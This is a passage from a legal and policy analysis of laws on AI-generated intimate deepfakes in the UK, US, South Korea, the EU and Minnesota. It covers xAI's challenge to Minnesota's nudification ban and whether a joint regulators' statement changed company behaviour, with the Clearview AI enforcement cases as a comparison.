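Countries disagree most about when the crime begins. In the UK, it was already illegal to share an intimate image of someone without consent, including an AI-made one, or to threaten to share it. Since 6 February 2026, it has also been illegal to create such an image or ask for one, even if no one ever shares it. The offence of requesting an image seems well suited to chatbots, because a user could otherwise argue that the chatbot had created it. Neither new offence applies to images made in January,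 though people who shared them may have broken the older law.

In the US, the federal Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish an intimate deepfake, or to threaten to, with up to two years in prison if it shows an adult and three if it shows a child. The Act does not punish someone who makes a fake nude of an adult and keeps it, though some state laws may.

South Korea goes further than the UK. Since a 2024 amendment, people who knowingly possess, buy, store or watch a sexual deepfake face up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won. Someone who makes one faces up to seven years, even if they never planned to share it. Members of a group chat can be punished for saving a fake of a classmate, whereas British and American law on pictures of adults focuses on people who make or share them. The South Korean approach may deter people from watching deepfakes, but it also gives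 the police many more suspects to investigate.

EU countries currently have different rules on sexual deepfakes. A 2024 directive on violence against women gives them until June 2027 to make it a crime to produce a sexual deepfake and then share it publicly, if this is likely to cause serious harm. The directive sets only a minimum, so making a deepfake without sharing it may remain legal in some countries and become a crime in others.

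The law is stricter almost everywhere for pictures of children. In the UK, possessing an intimate or sexual image of someone under 18 is a crime whether the image is real or artificial.

### Minnesota's law and the free-speech objection

Like the EU, Minnesota has tried to regulate the tools directly. Its law prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users turn a photo of an identifiable person into a realistic image showing an intimate body part that was not visible in the original. It is the first such ban in the United States, according to a Reuters report published by MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue for damages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). AI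 Challenge Watch reports in *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* that the penalty applies to each violation.

Minnesota lawmakers approved the state's AI nudification ban by 197 votes to 1 (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). It became law on 7 May and took effect on 1 August. On 27 July, xAI sued the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, arguing that the ban violates the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects free speech.

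xAI's main argument is that the law restricts speech because of its content. American courts usually uphold such a law only if it serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. xAI says that this one is overbroad. Fortune (2026) reports its complaint that the definition of "intimate part" includes parts of the body that people routinely display in public. If xAI is right about this, the Minnesota law may cover many of the swimwear pictures that the EU ban leaves out. The same breadth would make it more useful to the women Grok put in bikinis and harder to defend in court.

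The Minnesota Attorney General's Office opposed xAI's first request to halt the law, arguing that xAI was challenging the whole law before the state had enforced it against anyone. The company would therefore have to show that the law's unconstitutional uses outweigh its constitutional ones. The state says xAI has effectively conceded that the ban has many constitutional uses. The office's later *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* emphasises the amount of child sexual abuse material that products like Grok Imagine generate. This is the state's strongest argument, because the First Amendment does not protect sexual images of real children.

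A court blocked much of California's law on election deepfakes on free-speech grounds, while Minnesota's election deepfake law had survived a challenge as of July. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) thought the undressing ban was probably easier to defend than California's law, which affected political speech. This seems right, because a fake nude adds very little to public debate and does specific harm to the person it shows.

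So far the judges have mostly ruled on timing. District Judge Donovan Frank refused to halt the law on 31 July and again on 4 September, because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm. On 2 October, a federal appeals court put the law on hold while xAI appeals. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, so it is weak evidence of how the judges will rule on free speech, although CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* presents it as the court siding with xAI. The law was apparently still on hold in early December.

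xAI told the appeals court that Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections" against making nudified or sexualised images of real people. If so, complying should cost it little, but even a careful company might fear a $500,000 penalty for every picture that gets past its filters. The EU reduced this problem by allowing general image generators that have reasonable and adequate safeguards. Its legislators also defended the ban as a limited restriction on expression, because it covers only realistic pictures of identifiable people who have not consented. Minnesota could make its law easier to defend by adding a similar rule on safeguards and a narrow definition of intimate parts.

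### One picture under four kinds of law

Suppose that, in December 2026, a woman in an EU country posts a holiday photo on a large social network. A stranger asks the network's built-in image generator for a nude version, and the generator posts it beneath her photo. The first row of the table shows which laws apply to this case, and the other rows each change one fact.

| Picture | Data protection law | AI Act ban | Digital Services Act | Criminal law |
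|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nude version, posted publicly | Yes | Yes, if the safeguards are inadequate | Yes | In most countries |
| Bikini version, posted publicly | Yes | Usually no | If national law makes it illegal | Depends on the country |
| Nude version, kept in a private chat | Yes, for the company | Yes, if the safeguards are inadequate | Mostly no | Depends on the country |
| Fake video of a shopkeeper taking a bribe, posted publicly | Yes | No | If national law makes it illegal | Sometimes, for example as defamation |

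In the first case, the woman could deal with three authorities. The privacy regulator could order the company to erase the picture and change the product. The Commission could act against both the image generator and the platform, and the police could look for the stranger. The AI Act ban gives her no individual right to have the picture removed or to receive compensation, though it leaves her rights under national law intact. The GDPR and a report to the platform are more useful to her than the ban.

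The company could face several fines for the same picture. Authorities must take earlier penalties for the same conduct into account to keep the total proportionate, and must respect the rule against punishing anyone twice for the same offence. These limits will be hard to apply, because a missing filter can be a design fault under the GDPR, an inadequate safeguard under the AI Act and a failure to reduce risk under the Digital Services Act.

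Some of the demands on the company also conflict:

- The woman wants every copy erased, but the police and regulators may need one as evidence, though the GDPR's exception for legal claims eases this conflict.
- To detect repeated abuse, the company has to record prompts and uploaded photos, most of which are harmless. The AI Act amendment says that such monitoring must comply fully with privacy law, but not how long a company may keep the records.
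- A service that makes nude pictures only of people who agree has to prove their consent. It would end up with a list of names, faces and sexual preferences that a hacker could use for blackmail.
- To test whether a filter stops child sexual abuse material, a tester may have to produce some. The amendment allows this only where national law provides a defence, so a test that is lawful in one EU country could be a crime in another.

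Different laws can also split one product into regional versions. Ticong (2026) reports in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* that Grok had changed in Minnesota before the September ruling. A woman in Minnesota gains little from this change if someone in another state can still upload her photo. A company can avoid the problem most simply by applying its strictest rule on sexualised edits everywhere.

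The Commission enforces both the Digital Services Act and, for systems like Grok on X, the AI Act ban. But it needs the company's consent to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other. If X refused, the Commission might have to request the same internal document twice.

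## Can a statement without legal force change what companies do?

There is no penalty for ignoring the joint statement, whereas a company that breaks the AI Act's new ban can be fined up to 7% of its turnover. The statement could still influence companies indirectly if it helps regulators work together and makes it harder for a company to plead ignorance. So far, investigations and new laws explain the main known changes at X and xAI better than the statement does. Older cases against Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company, also suggest that agreement among regulators is not enough to make a foreign company comply.

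### What regulators hope to gain

The working group's co-chairs told Jahangir that sharing strategies lets authorities address AI-generated imagery through enforcement, policy and education, which they called "a more powerful and holistic approach". They added that the law explicitly allows many authorities to share information with foreign counterparts. The group had already argued in its 2025 report to the Global Privacy Assembly that cooperation "expands our collective capacity to take action".

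Even limited sharing can save time. For example, a Canadian investigator could suggest that a British colleague request xAI's impact assessment of the @Grok account. The British regulator could then use its own powers to demand the document, without the Canadian office sharing any confidential papers. A small authority that could not realistically investigate xAI could also learn which questions to ask a local company that rents an image generator.

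Owen Bennett, a specialist in international platform regulation, told Jahangir that the statement warns companies that regulators intend to share "supervisory insights and intelligence" if the companies don't cooperate. He thinks privacy regulators have an advantage over online safety regulators because their rules are more mature and they have more enforcement experience. He also thinks both kinds of regulator might pursue the same failure from different angles, as they have done over age checks. In the UK, the ICO and Ofcom are already both investigating X, but both investigations began before the statement. The ICO has not yet reached a result faster than Ofcom, despite its greater experience.

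The joint statement could also matter when a regulator sets a fine. Under the GDPR, regulators consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent, and a company that launched a photo editor without safeguards after 23 February 2026 would struggle to claim it had not been warned. But a judge still has to interpret the law of one country, and the number of signatories is not a legal argument. X Corp. and xAI also rejected the Canadian findings in June, despite the regulators' common position.

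Companies may also have heard of the statement from their lawyers. The law firm Matheson, which published a summary within two weeks, says it advises seven of the top 10 global technology brands. This is modest evidence that the statement reached the right people, but not that any company changed a product because of it.

### What the signatories cannot do

The joint statement gives no signatory new powers. Ireland's regulator can fine X, while Canada's cannot, and neither can make the other act. Secrecy rules can stop one authority from giving another the documents it has obtained.

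Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum thinks voluntary cooperation can be effective "even if it results in separate enforcement actions", although the signatories, unlike EU regulators, have no legal duty to cooperate. She told Jahangir that the statement shows the authorities see a big issue under privacy law and have the will to act. The co-chairs would probably agree with all of this. They differ from her mainly over what regulators can achieve against a company with no business presence in their countries, and she and the co-chairs both use Clearview as their example.

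### The Clearview AI cases

Clearview copies pictures of faces from public websites, including social networks, and turns each face into a set of numbers based on its measurements, without the consent of the people pictured. A customer, usually a police force, uploads a photo and receives matching pictures with links to the pages they came from.

Regulators in several countries reached similar conclusions about Clearview AI. The table draws mainly on PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* and the Court of Appeal for British Columbia's ruling in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026).

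| Authority | Date | Fine | Main demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's federal regulator, with Alberta, British Columbia and Québec | February 2021, with provincial orders later | None | Stop serving Canadian clients, stop collecting Canadians' faces and delete those already held |
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million | Delete Italians' pictures and biometric data |
| UK | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Stop collecting UK residents' data and delete it |
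| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Delete Greeks' pictures and biometric data |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in April 2023 | Stop collecting data without a legal basis and delete it within two months |
| Austria | May 2023 | None | Delete one complainant's data |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million | Stop the violations or pay up to about €5.1 million more |

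The UK investigated Clearview jointly with Australia, and four Canadian authorities also worked together. Zanfir-Fortuna notes that the EU cases largely came from national regulators acting individually. Clearview said it had no presence in Europe, so the GDPR's one-stop shop, under which a single regulator takes the lead, did not apply.

The EU fines against Clearview add up to €90.5 million, or €95.7 million with the extra French penalty. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, wrote that Clearview had challenged none of the EU decisions and was ignoring them, and that the regulators had found no way to enforce them. Jahangir calls collection "uneven" but does not name any regulator that has received its money.

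Fortune (2024) reports that France imposed the extra penalty because Clearview had not paid the original fine. EDPB's *Facial recognition* says it was because Clearview had not complied with the order on collecting and deleting data. Not complying with the order is more serious for the people in the database, because paying the fine would not have removed their faces from it.

Regulators and campaigners have since turned their attention to Clearview's managers. The Dutch regulator said in 2024 that it would investigate whether it could hold them personally liable. On 28 October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, which it says could expose executives to prison, particularly if they travel to Europe. Managers who want to travel there may take that risk more seriously than a fine against the company.

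Clearview did appeal its fine in the UK. In 2023, a tribunal ruled that the ICO had no jurisdiction over the company. A higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025 but did not decide whether the fine should stand, as RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026) explains. Clearview then got permission to take the jurisdiction question to the Court of Appeal.

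The three-day hearing began on 19 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the main questions. The UK GDPR covers some foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the UK, so the judges must decide whether Clearview does this itself or whether its processing is related to monitoring by its customers. Clearview also argues that work for foreign governments puts the processing outside the law's scope. The charity Privacy International, which supports the ICO in the case, replies that a private company cannot claim a protection that belongs to states.

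The court had apparently not ruled by early December. Even if the ICO wins, a tribunal will have to consider the fine itself, more than four years after the ICO imposed it. The co-chairs count these proceedings among the "notable compliance impacts" of the Clearview cases. This overstates their effect, because Clearview is fighting the order in court and has not yet complied with it.

**The Canadian orders.** The co-chairs' better example is Canada. Clearview left the Canadian market in July 2020, during the joint investigation, and the Court of Appeal for British Columbia thought the timing suggested that it left because of the investigation. But Clearview rejected the recommendations to stop collecting images of Canadians' faces and delete those it had, calling them unjustified and impossible to carry out. According to Torys' *BC court requires Clearview AI's facial recognition software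 to comply* (2025), the company intends to return to Canada eventually.

On 18 February 2026, five days before the joint statement, the court upheld British Columbia's order. The judges found that Clearview's continued collection of faces from people in the province was enough to bring the company under provincial law, even though it no longer did business there. The provincial commissioner had adopted the joint Canadian report in full, so the four authorities' shared work supported an order that was upheld twice in court. This is good evidence for joint investigations, in which regulators establish facts together, but the 2026 signatories agreed only to a general text.

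The order requires Clearview to make "best efforts" to stop collecting the pictures and to delete them, so it may be hard to tell whether the company has complied. Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada in April to hear an appeal, and the request was still undecided in early June, according to the court's *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026).

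Meanwhile, Clearview's collection grew. *Scraping The Surface* (Davidson and Ariganello, 2026) puts it at more than three billion images in its background to the Canadian cases. The British Columbia judges cite a 2023 figure of 30 billion, and by October 2025 the company was claiming more than 60 billion, according to noyb. Regulators seem to have had much more effect on where Clearview sells its product than on whose faces it collects.

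### Why an American regulator would matter

Clearview made larger concessions in the United States, where it is based. In litigation in Illinois, it agreed to take steps to stop collecting images of residents' faces and to block customers from searching the ones it already had. It told British Columbia's commissioner that it could not do something similar for people in that province, but did not explain why. Illinois has a biometric privacy law that lets people sue, and its courts can enforce judgments against Clearview's assets.

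Private lawsuits, however, are a poor substitute for a regulator. In July 2026 a US appeals court threw out a settlement between Clearview and people whose public photos it had used. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that the judges objected to the "meager" benefits for people elsewhere in the country, and said someone representing those people should have agreed to the deal first.

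US courts have traditionally refused to enforce other countries' fines, so foreign regulators cannot rely on them to collect. Zanfir-Fortuna thinks regulators in such cases need help from authorities in the company's own country, and says the United States should make a federal privacy law a priority.

A federal regulator would mainly enforce American law, so it would not automatically collect a French or Dutch fine. It could order a company to change its product in the United States, which would often change it everywhere, and it could exchange evidence with foreign regulators if Congress allowed it. Part of the gap is already closed for nude fakes, because the FTC enforces the Take It Down Act's removal deadline and state attorneys general have pursued xAI. A federal privacy law would help more with images those rules mostly miss, such as Grok's bikini edits or a fake video of a shopkeeper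 taking a bribe.

### Is an image generator like Clearview?

Clearview's experience is a poor guide to how X or OpenAI would respond to an order. Clearview's chief executive said in 2022 that the company had no clients or premises in France, which X could not claim. Most big AI developers have a presence in Europe, as Zanfir-Fortuna points out, and X has an Irish company that a regulator can fine. X and xAI also offer their services directly to people in Europe, so the GDPR applies to them whether or not they monitor anyone there.

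Compliance would also hurt an image generator's business less than it would hurt Clearview's. Clearview argues that a UK order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The company sells access to faces, which its software collects without regard to where people live. xAI, by contrast, could refuse every sexualised edit of a real person and still sell Grok's other features.

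Offshore undressing services such as ClothOff resemble Clearview much more closely. If Clearview could ignore about €90 million in EU fines, these services have little reason to worry about a statement that carries no fine. Regulators can more easily pressure the app stores and payment firms the services depend on, because many of those firms have offices and customers in the signatories' countries. The Dutch regulator took a similar approach when it warned that Dutch organisations using Clearview could expect heavy fines.

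### What would count as an effect?

The best evidence that the joint statement changed what a company does would be the company's own account of the change, especially if internal records supported it. A regulator or court could also rely on the statement in a decision, for example as proof that a company knew what regulators expected. A decision that only mentioned the statement would be much weaker evidence, because authorities often list their earlier work as background.

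Timing alone is weak evidence, because so much else happened in 2026. The main changes at the companies all have a more direct explanation:

| Change | Date | More direct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| xAI blocks many sexualised edits of real people | January 2026, before the statement | Public outcry and pressure from several governments |
| X Corp. adds Grok Imagine to its impact assessment | March 2026 | Canadian investigation, expanded in January |
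| US and UK platforms face 48-hour removal deadlines | May and June 2026 | New laws |
| X Corp. and xAI agree to audits and regular reports | By June 2026 | The Canadian Commissioner's recommendations |
| Grok changes in Minnesota | By September 2026 | State ban on nudification |
| Ten AI developers make or promise changes to how they handle personal data | By October 2026 | ICO programme that began in 2025 |

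The joint statement may have added some pressure in the later cases. When X Corp. and xAI negotiated with the Canadian Commissioner in the spring, for instance, they knew that 60 other regulators had signed it with him. But he would have made recommendations without the statement, and the companies still refused the most important one, to suspend Grok Imagine.

A better test would look at companies that no regulator was investigating. The largest of these had little room to improve, because ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama were already refusing the Reuters reporters' requests in January. Undressing services could have improved a lot but did not want to. If the statement changed anything, it was probably at smaller photo-editing apps and businesses that rent an image model, some of which may have had both weak filters and lawyers who read the regulators' announcements.

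Researchers could compare those companies' filters before and after 23 February only if someone had tested them beforehand. The working group could still write to the companies, as it did to social networks about data scraping, and ask what they had changed since February, when and why. It could also ask for test results.
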